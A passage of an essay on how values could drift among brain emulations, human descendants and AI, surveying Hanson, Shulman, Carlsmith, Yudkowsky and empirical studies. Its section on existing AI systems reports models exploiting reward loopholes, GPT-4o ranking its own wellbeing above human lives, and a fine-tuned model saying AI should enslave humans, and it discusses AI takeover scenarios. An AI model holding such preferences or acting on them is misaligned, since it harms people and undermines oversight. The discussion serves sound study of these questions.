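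Copying could also make a rare value common. If one of the thousand held a value that only one human in a million holds, and a fifth of all ems were copies of that person, then a fifth of em society would start out with that value. This could be a very large change in how common different values are, even though every value involved already existed in some human.

Hanson expects ems to have values closer to those of farming societies than ours are. They would put more weight on honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work, and less on sharing, leisure, travel and variety, though their attitudes to sex would stay more like foragers'. The main reason is that ems would be poor. New workers would be so cheap to make that wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of running an em. People in poor countries today tend to care more about conformity, religion and hard work than people in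 rich ones, and farmers in the past were poor too. Ems would also have to do much that doesn't come naturally to a species of foragers, such as working very long hours and living in crowded cities, so strong social pressure might again be useful.

A 2016 Econlib review of the book objects that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated. That could be true of individuals even if richer societies are more liberal. If everyone in a rich country scored 7 for tolerance and everyone in a poor one scored 3, income would make no difference to tolerance within either country, but the rich country would still be more tolerant. Hanson also accepts that wealth isn't the main reason some individuals are more liberal than others.

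A harder problem for the forecast is that ems would be poor in a different way from farmers. Farmers had reason to fear hunger and disease, while ems would have low wages but no need to suffer from either. If farmers conformed because they feared starvation, low wages alone might not make ems conform. But low wages might be enough if what farmers feared was losing their livelihood, because an em who can't pay for her hardware has to end or retire to a very slow existence.

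The Econlib review also argues that biological humans would own so much of the wealth that they would seem to be in charge. In that case, human customers and voters would strongly influence which ems got copied, and human values would shape em values from outside. Hanson expects humans to grow richer while their share of all wealth falls, so this influence might not last.

Hanson expects ems' interest in things like art, sex and parenting to weaken, but in any case thinks they are unlikely to lose any big human capacity completely. The features that support social life, or that humans share with most mammals, would last longest because so much else in the mind depends on them. If this is right, em values would change a great deal but remain fairly familiar, and farming societies would be a reasonable place to look for clues about them.

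### Selection among copies

Shulman describes a way to change minds without understanding them. A company could make thousands or millions of copies of one em, train each copy or alter its software in a different way, and test the results. It would keep the best copies and delete the rest. Most alterations would harm the mind, but a few might make it more productive, and the company would start the next round from those copies.

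Repeated rounds of alteration could take values outside the human range, which selecting from existing people can't do. If each round made ems a tenth of a human standard deviation more devoted to work, then after a hundred rounds the average em would be ten standard deviations above the human average. If devotion to work is normally distributed among humans, nobody who has ever lived would be that devoted. This assumes that the company keeps finding useful alterations. Hanson's view that complex minds are hard to redesign is a reason to doubt that it would, but only experiments on emulations could settle the question.

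Such experiments would be much easier with ems who didn't mind deletion. The same attitude would be useful in ordinary work. People's output varies a lot with tiredness and boredom, so an employer could save an em's state when she was at her best, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, ems who refused to work this way might not earn enough to keep running. This is Shulman's main reason for expecting superorganisms, the groups of copies whose members sacrifice themselves for the group.

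Superorganisms might also have an advantage in war. Suppose one country could destroy another by striking first, but would lose 90% of its inhabitants in retaliation. Inhabitants who cared mainly about themselves would each see a 90% chance of death as a disaster. A superorganism could replace its lost members from saved copies, so it might consider the war worth fighting.

Selection for this behaviour wouldn't show whether ems had new values or, as with Hanson's spurs, only an unusual belief about survival. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the person dies. The first superorganisms could therefore consist of people with quite ordinary values. Stranger values would be more likely later, if competition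 forced everyone to adopt alterations that raised output but risked changing what ems cared about.

For the most extreme outcome, Shulman refers to *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), in which Nick Bostrom warns that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely remove happiness, humour and conscious experience, since these may take up time and computing power. Humans have these traits because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, or because they came with other traits that did. Neither reason guarantees that they would help an emulation do office work.

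Assadi compares the loss of such features to whales losing their feet. Whales show that selection can remove something that once mattered, but they lost their feet because feet were of little use in the sea. Happiness might stay useful to ems. If enjoyment is part of how minds learn or keep themselves going, an em without it would work less well, and competition would preserve enjoyment. Hanson cites the tendency of productive people to be happier as a point in favour of the em world. Nobody knows whether heavily altered minds would show the same tendency, or whether a mind could do everything an employer wants without being conscious.

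### A future that nobody chose

Assadi calls outcomes like these an "evolutionary future", meaning one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost none of the most powerful actors would have chosen before the competition began. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied doesn't count, because they chose it. Neither does a market that a society sets up on purpose. An evolutionary future could turn out well, since the definition concerns only how it came about.

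The timing matters because people tend to approve of the lives they are used to. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says that whoever lives in the future will probably think it a reasonable way for things to be. Ems who had come to love constant work might sincerely say that they would have chosen their world, but it would still be an evolutionary future if almost nobody had wanted it beforehand.

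Competition could shape the future permanently in two ways. It might continue, with the same practices winning forever once technology stops advancing. Or it might end, leaving the survivors free to choose but with values that competition had shaped. Even a short period of competition among minds that copy themselves every day could have lasting effects in the second way.

People in rich countries may underestimate this danger because they live under unusually weak competitive pressure. Their incomes are well above subsistence because economies have grown faster than populations. Assadi doubts that this can last. If the laws of nature limit how well each task can be done, technology will eventually stop improving much, and growth will slow. Populations could then catch up, particularly if they consisted of digital minds, which are very easy to copy.

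In Assadi's account, any of three conditions could in principle prevent an evolutionary future:

- a world government that bans practices which would win but which people don't want
- agreements between independent states or groups that are strong enough to do the same
- technology that favours defence so heavily that a group can safely ignore its competitors.

No government has ever ruled the whole world, but agreements have sometimes worked without one. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, solved overfishing by limiting licences and dividing their waters into numbered places. They drew lots for starting places, moved along one place each day, and enforced the rules themselves. Countries have also cooperated to limit gases that damage the ozone layer. Distance protected the Andaman islanders well until ships could reach them, and distances in space might one day protect whole civilisations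 in the same way.

Assadi gives a formula for the lowest probability that someone should assign to an evolutionary future. The vertical bar means "given that":

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements | no world government) × P(no strong defence | neither of the other two)

A person who thinks each of the three conditions has an even chance of failing gets a ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%, chance that all three fail. A person who is 80% confident that each condition holds, even if the earlier ones fail, gets only 0.8%. That much confidence may be hard to justify, because the conditions could easily fail together. For example, states that are too suspicious of one another to form a government would probably struggle to enforce other agreements too.

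The formula holds only if competition is certain to produce an evolutionary future when all three conditions fail. That assumption seems too strong, since competition might favour something people would have chosen anyway. The formula also leaves out human extinction and the chance that AI takes control, and including them would lower the overall probability.

Superorganisms could help to stop the competition that produces them. As Shulman explains, copies of one trusted mind could staff an army, a civil service and a police force without disagreeing about their aims. Two hostile countries could send joint teams of their own copies to look for banned weapons, and regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier version so that they kept no military secrets. These methods would work equally well for a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Shulman therefore recommends selecting and testing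 the first ems very carefully, in the hope that any lasting system would start from humane values.

### Loosening the genetic anchor

Human values could also lose their shared genetic basis among people who never become ems. At present, culture makes values vary, but their genetic part is nearly the same in almost everyone and hardly changes. With the help of superintelligent AI, people could change that part through genetic engineering and connect their brains to computers. They would have good reasons to begin, such as making their children less prone to cruelty or more concerned about strangers. Unlike fashions, genetic changes have no built-in tendency to reverse.

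Even an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably pursued what humans want, might not prevent this. Once technology makes people's wants easy to change, an AI that follows those wants has no fixed target. The AI would also help create the culture and technology that change them. It would be like a self-driving car that steers by a weathervane on its front, while the car's own movement turns the vane.

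In a pessimistic version of this argument, values would follow a random walk through a space of about a billion dimensions, moving further and further from anything human. The billion figure is an estimate of how much information human values contain. The genetic part has to fit into the genome, and most of the cultural part would fit into books.

The amount of information needed to describe something is a poor guide to how many ways it can vary. A detailed photograph of a door may contain millions of bytes, but the door can only open and close. When Jackson and Medvedev compared countries' answers to 40 questions from the World Values Survey, two dimensions accounted for most of the variation. Describing all possible values would take far more than two dimensions, since 40 questions cover so little, but the result suggests that many human values vary together.

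Adding dimensions also doesn't by itself make a random walk go further. If every step has length 1, the typical distance after 100 steps is 10, whether there are two dimensions or a billion. The distance grows with the number of dimensions only if values change separately in every dimension in each generation. If those changes were all typically the same size, a walk in a billion dimensions would go about 32,000 times as far as a walk in one. But it is hard to believe that a society would change a billion aspects of its values independently in each generation.

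The prediction is right that values would be unlikely to return to where they started. Someone who wanders at random on a one- or two-dimensional grid, one step at a time, will eventually return to the starting point. In three dimensions the chance of ever returning is about 34%, and in a billion dimensions it is about one in two billion.

Even if values never returned to their starting point, not every human value would be lost. With so many dimensions, a random step is almost always in a direction unrelated to the original values, so it adds something new and leaves the old values nearly as they were. Suppose the original values have a combined strength of 10, and each step adds a strength of 1 in a random direction. After 100 steps, the additions together are about as strong as the original values. After 10,000, they are about ten times as strong. People would still care about what their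 ancestors cared about, but those concerns would have less and less influence on what they did.

Values might also drift only within limits, even if AI and human wants affect each other chaotically, as the pessimistic argument has it, so that tiny differences have large and unpredictable effects. The weather is chaotic, but London never reaches 200 degrees. People who could edit their own minds would still have to cooperate with one another, which might keep some of their values within bounds. The need to cooperate would probably do little to preserve a love of music, or concern for beings too weak to be worth cooperating with.

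Deliberate editing could move values much faster than a random walk, because the edits could all go in the same direction. If every generation made its children slightly more obedient than itself, no change would cancel an earlier one, and each generation might approve of the small change it made.

An aligned AI might foresee all this. If people alive today didn't want their descendants' values to drift, an AI that pursued their wishes could warn them and help them limit how far anyone may edit a mind. Those limits would last only if the AI kept giving weight to the wishes of people who had died. If it served only the living, any later generation could ask it to remove the limits.

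## Whether AI would change values more than other descendants would

The later generations who removed those limits might include AI systems that had never been human. Many people expect such systems to have much stranger values than human descendants would, a view Hanson has disputed for years. In *On Value Drift* (2018), he accepts that an AI that isn't based on a human brain could in principle hold any possible value. But he expects AI systems in the near future to fill social roles close to the ones humans have filled, which would keep their values fairly familiar. He also sees no obvious limit to how far human values can move. Most past changes happened because new humans differed from older ones, so he asks why new humans with new values should worry us less than new AIs with new values.

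### Value change without AI

*AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), another of Hanson's posts, rests the case on three assumptions:

- Human cultures can differ enormously, as anthropologists have shown.
- Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed at a pace that roughly followed technological and economic change.
- Technological and economic change will speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

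Together these imply that our descendants will soon have very different values even if nobody builds advanced AI. At fifty times the present pace, 20 years would bring as much cultural change as 1,000 years would now. People could then live alongside younger, more powerful generations whose values they reject.

The second assumption may not hold at such speeds. Generational turnover would replace only about a third of adults in 20 years, so the rest would have to change their minds far more than the panel studies suggest. A developer, by contrast, can retrain or replace an AI system within months.

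Hanson makes a similar concession about emulations in *How Culturally Plastic?*. He expects emulations to have enough subjective time to adapt to their new way of life, but leaves open how far biological humans would adapt in the few calendar years their era might last. His comparison is therefore more convincing over many human generations than over a few decades.

### An argument that may prove too much

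In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) summarises their reasoning roughly as follows.

1. Knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances.
2. So nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are far more powerful.
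3. Killing humans would help them achieve most of the things they could want, so they will do it.
4. Minds that are happy, or that contain anything else of value, are rare among possible minds, so training is unlikely to produce them.

Hanson objects that these steps don't depend on anything special about AI. Selection and training will also change our biological descendants. If we divided all future beings into a small group, "us", and a much larger and more powerful group, "them", the same reasoning would imply that they will kill us and that neither group will be happy. Few people believe this about their own descendants, so Hanson concludes that the argument proves too much.

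Some people answer that AI might change faster than other descendants. Hanson replies that human culture can change quickly too, and that he doesn't see why calendar time should matter. He would measure time by how many events the beings involved live through. Suppose human culture would take 300 years to reach some set of values that AI would reach in three. Values would change by the same amount in both cases, but people alive at the start would live to see only the faster change, so those who mainly fear being killed have good reason to care about calendar time. The faster change would also leave much less time to notice and correct a mistake.

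Others answer that AIs are more pliable than humans, meaning that training can change their desires more easily. Hanson sees much less difference, because culture also makes humans quite pliable.

Even if Hanson is right on both points, the comparison implies only that the values of AI and other descendants may change to a similar degree, and both could change without limit. Hanson mentions people who say that the future couldn't possibly change as much as the past has, and regards their view as a comforting faith. But if AI differs from other descendants, the past might still limit what humans will value but not what AI will value.

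### What training leaves open

Yudkowsky and Soares think the link between what developers train an AI to do and what it ends up wanting is complicated, and perhaps unpredictable even in principle. Training rewards certain behaviour in a limited range of situations. Many different motives could produce that behaviour, and those motives may lead to very different choices once the AI has new options.

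One analogy comes from evolution. Energy-rich food helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and a taste for sweetness helped them find it. People later invented sucralose, which many enjoy even though it provides almost no energy. Similarly, an AI that behaved obediently during training might later prefer some imitation of obedience that its developers never imagined.

These examples show a gap between the results that selection favoured and what a creature wants. They don't show anyone acquiring a new value, since people liked sweetness before sucralose and still liked it afterwards. An AI could likewise finish training with values that nobody intended and never change them again. Hanson is mostly concerned with how values change from one generation to the next, while Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly concerned with a single large jump when people first create powerful AI.

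It is also unclear how unpredictable the jump would be. In a comment on a repost of Hanson's essay, Falk Lieder argues that people could have predicted a liking for ice cream and sucralose. He reasons that any creature with limited brainpower needs simple ways to tell that it has achieved something useful, such as finding food. These check only a few features, so new things with the same features will set them off. Erich Grunewald replies that this works for ice cream but not for peacocks' tails, let alone poetry, chess or monasticism. Both could be right, because we may be able to predict that a trained mind will want some things its training didn't aim at, but not what most of those things will be.

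Hanson doubts that predicting an AI's values from its training is as hard as the book implies. If people could predict even the broad features of those values, they could try to build AIs whose broad features they liked. He also suspects that joy is common among minds, and that people might have a long time to observe AIs and reward the behaviour they want.

A reply under *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, apparently by one of the book's authors, compares a mind to a car engine. Most ways of putting iron together don't make a good engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin it, but someone who understands engines may well be able to change one without breaking it. On this view, good things survive into the future because beings who care about them deliberately make other beings who care about them.

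Hanson asked in return whether people are any better at making informed changes to their human descendants than to AI. Parents do have little idea how a child's brain works, but they don't need to know, because they pass on a design that already works. Each child gets nearly the same genes as earlier humans, and upbringing then adjusts the result. AI developers have no such design to copy.

### The bias that human biology supplies

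Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, makes a similar point without predicting catastrophe. He thinks human biology gives people at least a very strong bias towards some values, and perhaps sets hard limits, but that AI systems need not share these constraints. An AI revolution could therefore turn out much worse by our standards than farming did by foragers' standards.

Garfinkel thinks human values have changed largely because technology and the economy changed. He doesn't think changes in values have been the main cause of long-run social change. The shift to farming, for example, didn't happen because people had become less fond of equality. He guesses that if technology and the economy had stood still, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from the average society of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did. If so, AI could change human values a good deal just by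 changing how people live, whatever its own goals.

Hanson uses anthropology to answer claims about biology. Foragers would have objected to the marriage, property and inequality of farming life, and a farmer from a thousand years ago would have been shocked by voting, skyscrapers and widespread promiscuity. Yet people adapted to farming over tens of thousands of years, and to industry in a few centuries. Anyone who insisted that human nature would prevent either change would have been wrong.

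In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases two debates about this. In one, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that many values change while a core, such as caring about the experience of happiness, stays much the same. Hanson replies that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. In the other, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he would be mostly fine with a galaxy that had the values of China in 2000 BC. He thinks physical, biological humans share something that makes most of their societies acceptable to him.

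Anthropology can't settle whether AI would change values more than other descendants would. It shows that one kind of brain can support very different cultures, which is good evidence against a narrow limit on human values. But anthropologists have studied only human societies, so the variation they have found doesn't show how much values could differ among beings without human biology.

Hanson also has a more direct reason to expect AI values to resemble ours. In Lantz's paraphrase, companies will sell more AIs if the AIs act as though they share their customers' values. We raise children similarly, pressing them to act on our values until they hold those values themselves. This pressure would matter most while humans were the main customers, since AI systems that traded mostly with one another might have less reason to please us.

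The comparison with children also assumes that an AI would respond to the pressure as a child does. A contribution to *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion* objects that AI has a "value loading problem" that emulations don't have. Developers have to find some way to put values into an AI unless they copy a person's brain. Acting on a value because it brings some benefit is also different from holding it. A salesman who is friendly only to customers may behave exactly like a friendly person until he retires.

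### Whether the fear of AI is fair

Hanson often accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, or treating it as an outsider without good reason. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), he attributes this partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the accusation in a series of essays called *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024):

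1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless.
2. In fact, AIs are no more likely than future humans to do or have any of these.
3. So the greater fear of AIs is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

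Carlsmith thinks the second step is the important one. It rests on the claims that AIs will be more like us than people expect and that future humans will be less like us. He thinks the first claim needs more support. Training an AI to fit into the human economy doesn't guarantee that its values resemble ours, and laws that protect humans may not hold once AIs have most of the power.

Carlsmith takes the second support more seriously, though he suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified ancient Greeks would be by our values if they had time to reflect. He argues that if Hanson is right, and human values will drift until the future is worthless by our standards, then people who care about the future have a reason to seek more influence over their human descendants, but no new reason to relax about AI. Carlsmith is uneasy about this conclusion because trying to control what later people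 value is also dangerous.

### Fragile values and trust between people

Yudkowsky argues that value is "fragile", meaning that a future shaped by values only slightly different from ours could be almost worthless to us. For example, beings who shared all our values except variety might repeat one perfect experience forever. Carlsmith argues that this reasoning, if it works, should also make people afraid of one another.

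The best general argument for fragility that Carlsmith has found concerns goals pursued to the extreme. Two sets of values may agree about ordinary choices but disagree completely about the best possible use of a galaxy. He borrows a comparison from the essayist Scott Alexander, who describes several train lines that run together through the middle of a city and then separate. Passengers can ignore which line they are on until the lines split.

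Suppose Ann and Bob each score a million possible futures, and their scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. If Bob chooses his favourite, his score for it will typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above average. Ann's score for it will average 0.9 × 4.9, or about 4.4. Her own favourite would score about 4.9, so she would lose only about a tenth of that by letting Bob choose. Value is fragile only if the correlation collapses among the most extreme futures. If it fell to zero there, Ann could expect Bob's choice to be no better for her than a random one. Carlsmith notes that people who believe in fragility still need to explain when and why this collapse would happen.

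If small differences between human and AI values would lead to very different futures, small differences among humans probably would too. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might empty it of life. Carlsmith has friends who would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of pleasant experiences in a simulated world, both of which Yudkowsky has given as examples of futures without value.

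Taken further, this reasoning would mean that a person couldn't trust even her later self with the future, because reading a book or falling in love may slightly change what she cares about. Carlsmith neither accepts this conclusion nor attributes it to Yudkowsky. He uses it to show that anyone who trusts other humans must either reject part of the argument or explain why humans are similar enough to trust. One possible explanation is that people would agree after enough reflection, but nobody has shown that they would.

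For the same reason, fragility can't show that AI would change values more than other descendants would. It implies that small and large differences in values could both lead to a worthless future. An AI whose values were 99% like ours might then be as dangerous as one whose values were completely different.

### Evidence from existing AI systems

Researchers can now study values in AI systems directly, at least in language models, which learn to predict and produce text from human writing. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a theoretical reason to expect these models to have values like ours. Living things must keep themselves alive, and evolution has given them drives that help them do so. A language model produces text for people, and its goals come from their requests. Heylighen concludes that it has no drive for survival or dominance, but that it picks up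 human values along with human knowledge because the text it learns from contains both.

This theory probably describes the first stage of training better than the later ones. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for good results, and Heylighen accepts that a system trained this way may exploit loopholes in the reward. A persistent habit of seeking reward could then come from this training rather than from anything people wrote. Experiments can help distinguish a new value from a human value the model learned from text, or from merely unusual behaviour.

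**Consistent preferences.** In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500. They wanted to know whether the answers were random or fitted a single ranking. In their statistical model, each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*ₓ and a variance *σ*ₓ², and the chance that a language model prefers *x* to *y* is

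P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, so two outcomes with equal average utility each have a 50% chance of being preferred. Larger models fitted this pattern better. The largest models also had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) less than 1% of the time.

Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. OpenAI presumably intended neither preference. But people have always valued human life, and have often valued some lives more than others, so the first preference is an unusual version of an old value. Concern for oneself is also old, although it is new for an AI to have it. The method also forces a model to choose,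 so a slight preference could look like a firm exchange rate. The consistency of the models' choices is good evidence that they have something like preferences, but it is weak evidence that any of those preferences is a new value.

*Values in the Wild* (2025), by Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, studied the values that the company's model Claude expressed to real users. They took 700,000 anonymised conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for more than factual answers. A language model then identified 3,307 values in Claude's replies. The most common included helpfulness, professionalism and transparency.

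Nearly all of these are human values that Claude could have learned from text or from its developers. A few conversations expressed dominance or amorality, which are also familiar from human history. The researchers thought these conversations probably came from users who had bypassed the model's usual rules.

Unlike a questionnaire, this method has no fixed list of values, so it could in principle find a new one. But the language model that sorted the values had to describe each one in ordinary words. If Claude had cared about something people have no word for, the model would probably have given it the nearest familiar label. The study is therefore better evidence that Claude expresses many human values than that it has no others.

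In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models interact without human guidance, repeatedly pairing them at random within groups of 24 to 200. Each member of a pair chose a name from a shared list, and both gained points if they chose the same one. Each model could remember only its own recent rounds, but the groups still settled on a shared name. Groups sometimes favoured one name over others even though the individual models had shown no initial preference.

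The models chose a shared name only to score points, so the name isn't a value. If the rules had rewarded mismatched names, the models would presumably have stopped agreeing. The experiment shows that groups of AI systems can develop habits that nobody gave them and that tests of single models would miss. Human societies have sometimes come to treat their conventions, such as some table manners, as good in themselves. Whether groups of AI systems would do the same is unknown.

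In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class.

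The control suggests that the model responded to what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, and not just to the flawed code. The resulting behaviour was strange, but stories about machines that want to enslave people are common, and the model's training data probably included many of them. This looks more like a switch from one familiar character to another than the appearance of a new value.

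The speed of the switch counts against Hanson's claim that humans and AIs are about equally pliable. A few thousand examples on one narrow task changed how the model talked about humanity in general, while adults in the panel studies usually changed only modestly over years. Humans can probably end up with a very wide range of values, but changing any one person's values takes much more. The comparison is rough, because a model's stated opinions may be easier to change than its deeper motives, if it has any.

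These four studies mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are far more capable. None of the studies found a clear case of a new value in the strict sense. One would expect this if models learn their values from human text, but also if researchers can recognise only values they already know.

### Values that people adopt because of AI

AI could also change what people value without holding any values of its own. To model how this might happen, Danaher borrows a structure from Morris but replaces sources of energy with forms of intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems in different environments. A society can rely on the intelligence of individuals, groups or machines, and each form tends to encourage values that support it.

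Danaher places self-reliance, cohesion and leisure at the corners of a triangle, with real societies somewhere inside it. Tools that enhance people's own abilities encourage self-reliance, and tools that help them communicate encourage cohesion. At the leisure corner, machines do all the important thinking, human intelligence loses its value, and people are at best the beneficiaries of what machines achieve, as in the film *WALL-E*. Danaher thinks history was mostly a contest between self-reliance and cohesion until artificial intelligence added the third corner.

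The triangle can't contain every possible future. Suppose a society mixes the values of the three corners in proportions of 50% individual, 30% collective and 20% artificial. Every value in that mixture must already be present at one of the corners. If AI led people to treat silence as sacred, no point in the triangle would represent their society. This limit comes from how Danaher drew the triangle, which he presents as a simplified sketch of the coming decades that others should extend.

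AI could change human values without having strange values of its own. Even if an AI system had no preferences and did exactly what people asked, people might stop admiring hard work and learning, because neither would achieve much that a machine couldn't. An AI with very strange values could also leave human values as they were, if people never let it act on those values or never noticed them.

Many technologies have changed what people value. The contraceptive pill, for example, helped to change sexual morality. These precedents give some idea of how far AI might change human values, but they are poor evidence about change that comes from AI having values of its own, because no earlier technology had any.

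Whether society's values have changed may depend on who counts as a member. Suppose AI systems eventually make up 90% of all minds and share no values with humans, while no human's values have changed. If only humans count, *D*, the share of weight that has moved, is 0. If every mind counts equally, *D* is 0.9, because 90% of the weight has moved to values that no human holds.

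## What makes a value alien from a humanist standpoint

From a humanist standpoint, people ask what place a value could have in a recognisably human life. A value is alien from that standpoint if they can't understand it, or if they understand it but can't see it as worth holding. Humans may still understand, or even admire, a value that no human holds. Someone who calls a future value "alien" could also mean that it is unfamiliar or wrong, but neither of those judgements depends on a humanist standpoint.

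Some past human values seem strange now but are still understandable. According to the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, Europeans once gave no credit for sincerity (*Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, 1998). To Catholics, a Protestant who died for his faith had died for nonsense, and the more sincere he was, the more dangerous. Many people today respect a martyr even if they think his beliefs are false. The older attitude makes sense if only one faith saves souls, because a sincere heretic may then lead more people astray than a hypocrite.

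A value imagined for a machine can seem ordinary. People have admired explorers for thousands of years, yet *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) suggests that a superintelligence might have goals "extremely alien" to common human ones, such as exploring the universe. A machine that sacrificed everything else to exploration would be frightening because of how highly it ranked the goal, not because the goal was strange.

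| Value | Familiar? | Understandable? | Attractive? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving heretics no credit for sincerity | Not to most people now | Yes | To few | Probably |
| A machine's wish to explore the universe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it costs too much |
| Nazi ideals of racial supremacy | Yes, from history | Yes, in Berlin's view | No | Yes |
| Worshipping wood simply because it is wood | No | Apparently not | No | Not if it harms nobody |

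Nazi ideals count as alien in the weaker sense that we can't see them as worth holding, so history already contains some alien values. Values that people can't understand at all would be more unusual, and several philosophers have argued that no human, or even no mind of any kind, could hold them.

### Berlin's finite list

Berlin thinks that people pursue many values, which often conflict, but that the number is finite: "let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26". He thinks anyone with enough imagination can understand why someone else pursues a value she doesn't share, and what might lead her to pursue it in the same circumstances. Berlin detested Nazi values but didn't think the Nazis were insane. He argues that people with enough false beliefs about race could come to see those values as their only salvation.

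Societies could differ enormously even if they all drew on the same finite list of values, since just 26 values can be ranked in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways. People may also start to pursue values that nobody pursued before. Berlin claims that nobody before the eighteenth century could have accepted that a society with many opinions is better than one with a single binding opinion. He claims that valuing sincerity was new too.

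If Berlin is right, these are better candidates for new values than sustainability or informational privacy. But he links both to the spreading idea that a question can have more than one answer. That is a change in belief, and it may only have led people to apply older values, such as honesty and courage, in a new way. He also seems to exaggerate how new the respect for sincerity was. In the twelfth century, the philosopher Peter Abelard argued that those who persecuted Christ out of conscience would have been more at fault if they had spared him against their conscience.

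Whether a value seems alien also depends on what "understand" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* distinguishes understanding why someone holds a value from feeling that the value has some claim on us. Many people feel the pull of the painter Gauguin's devotion to art, even if they would put their families first. Few feel any pull from Nazi values, which Berlin explains by false beliefs. False beliefs can make almost anything understandable, even worshipping wood, if the worshipper thinks that spirits live in it. Worshipping wood is baffling only if he has no further reason for it, but most people would also struggle to give a further reason for valuing happiness.

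Berlin's limit depends on what he means by a human being. He writes that people can pursue only certain values while remaining human. Like Lewis, who thought nobody could invent a value, he was thinking of human minds. If engineers altered an em until it worshipped wood for no further reason, Berlin could say it was no longer human, but this wouldn't stop the engineers.

### Whether anything can be wanted

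The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked in *Intention* (1957) what we should make of someone who says he simply wants a saucer of mud. She thought we can understand a want only if the person sees the thing "under the aspect of some good", and only if what he sees in it really is one of the forms of good, as Bond explains in *On Desiring the Desirable*. If the man thinks mud will cure his rash, we understand him even if he is mistaken, because health is a form of good. If he sees nothing good about having the mud, Anscombe thought the word "want" has lost its sense. Many philosophers disagree, as Frey (2023) acknowledges, because people often seem to do things without seeing them as good.

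Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, argues that Anscombe's example of a man who wants a saucer of mud is puzzling partly because it is incomplete. Someone who says "I want a fish" probably wants to eat one if he is in a restaurant, and to catch one if he is sitting on a riverbank with a rod. We have no such habits to help us interpret a want for mud. But if the man says he wants somebody to bring him a saucer of mud and put it in his hands, we know exactly what he wants, but not why. Lenman concludes that the case shows that some wants are baffling, not that they are meaningless.

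Lenman also thinks that odd desires seem senseless partly because philosophers describe them in isolation. One example, from Warren Quinn, is a man who wants to turn on radios without caring whether he hears anything. An ordinary listener's desire to turn on a radio fits with many of his other desires, such as to enjoy music, to avoid looking back on a joyless life, and to be liked. An AI could have an equally rich set of desires about mud. It might compare different muds, regret losing one, and give up other things to protect its collection. We might never see the appeal, but we could describe what the AI cared about and predict many of its choices.

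Philippa Foot set a similar limit on what people can call good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she compared goodness with pride. A gardener can't intelligibly stay proud of winning a pumpkin prize after learning that someone else's pumpkin won. A person also can't intelligibly be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour without some special background, such as recovery from a stroke. Likewise, a man who calls it a duty to clasp his hands three times an hour isn't making a moral judgement unless he can connect the clasping with human good or harm.

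Foot's argument limits what we can recognise as a moral value, but not what a mind can value. If Foot is right, a civilisation of machines devoted to clasping their hands would have no morality, however strictly they kept to the rule. But such machines could exist, and they would still treat clasping as good in itself and let it guide their choices.

In her later work, Foot also applied "good" to plants and animals, which suggests a way to extend her test beyond humans. Lenman takes up Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of the kudzu vine, an invasive plant. Anyone who wants one wants it weak and stunted, but a spreading vine is still in good condition as a vine. A machine's values might similarly make sense as good for that kind of machine, even if they were terrible for us. The test would be hard to apply to a machine whose designers could change its goals at any time, because it would have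 no settled way of life to judge its values by.

### What interpretation requires

Donald Davidson's argument applies to any being that thinks, human or not. In *Expressing Evaluations*, he imagines an interpreter who doesn't know a word of a speaker's language.

1. At first, the interpreter can tell only which sentences the speaker would prefer to be true.
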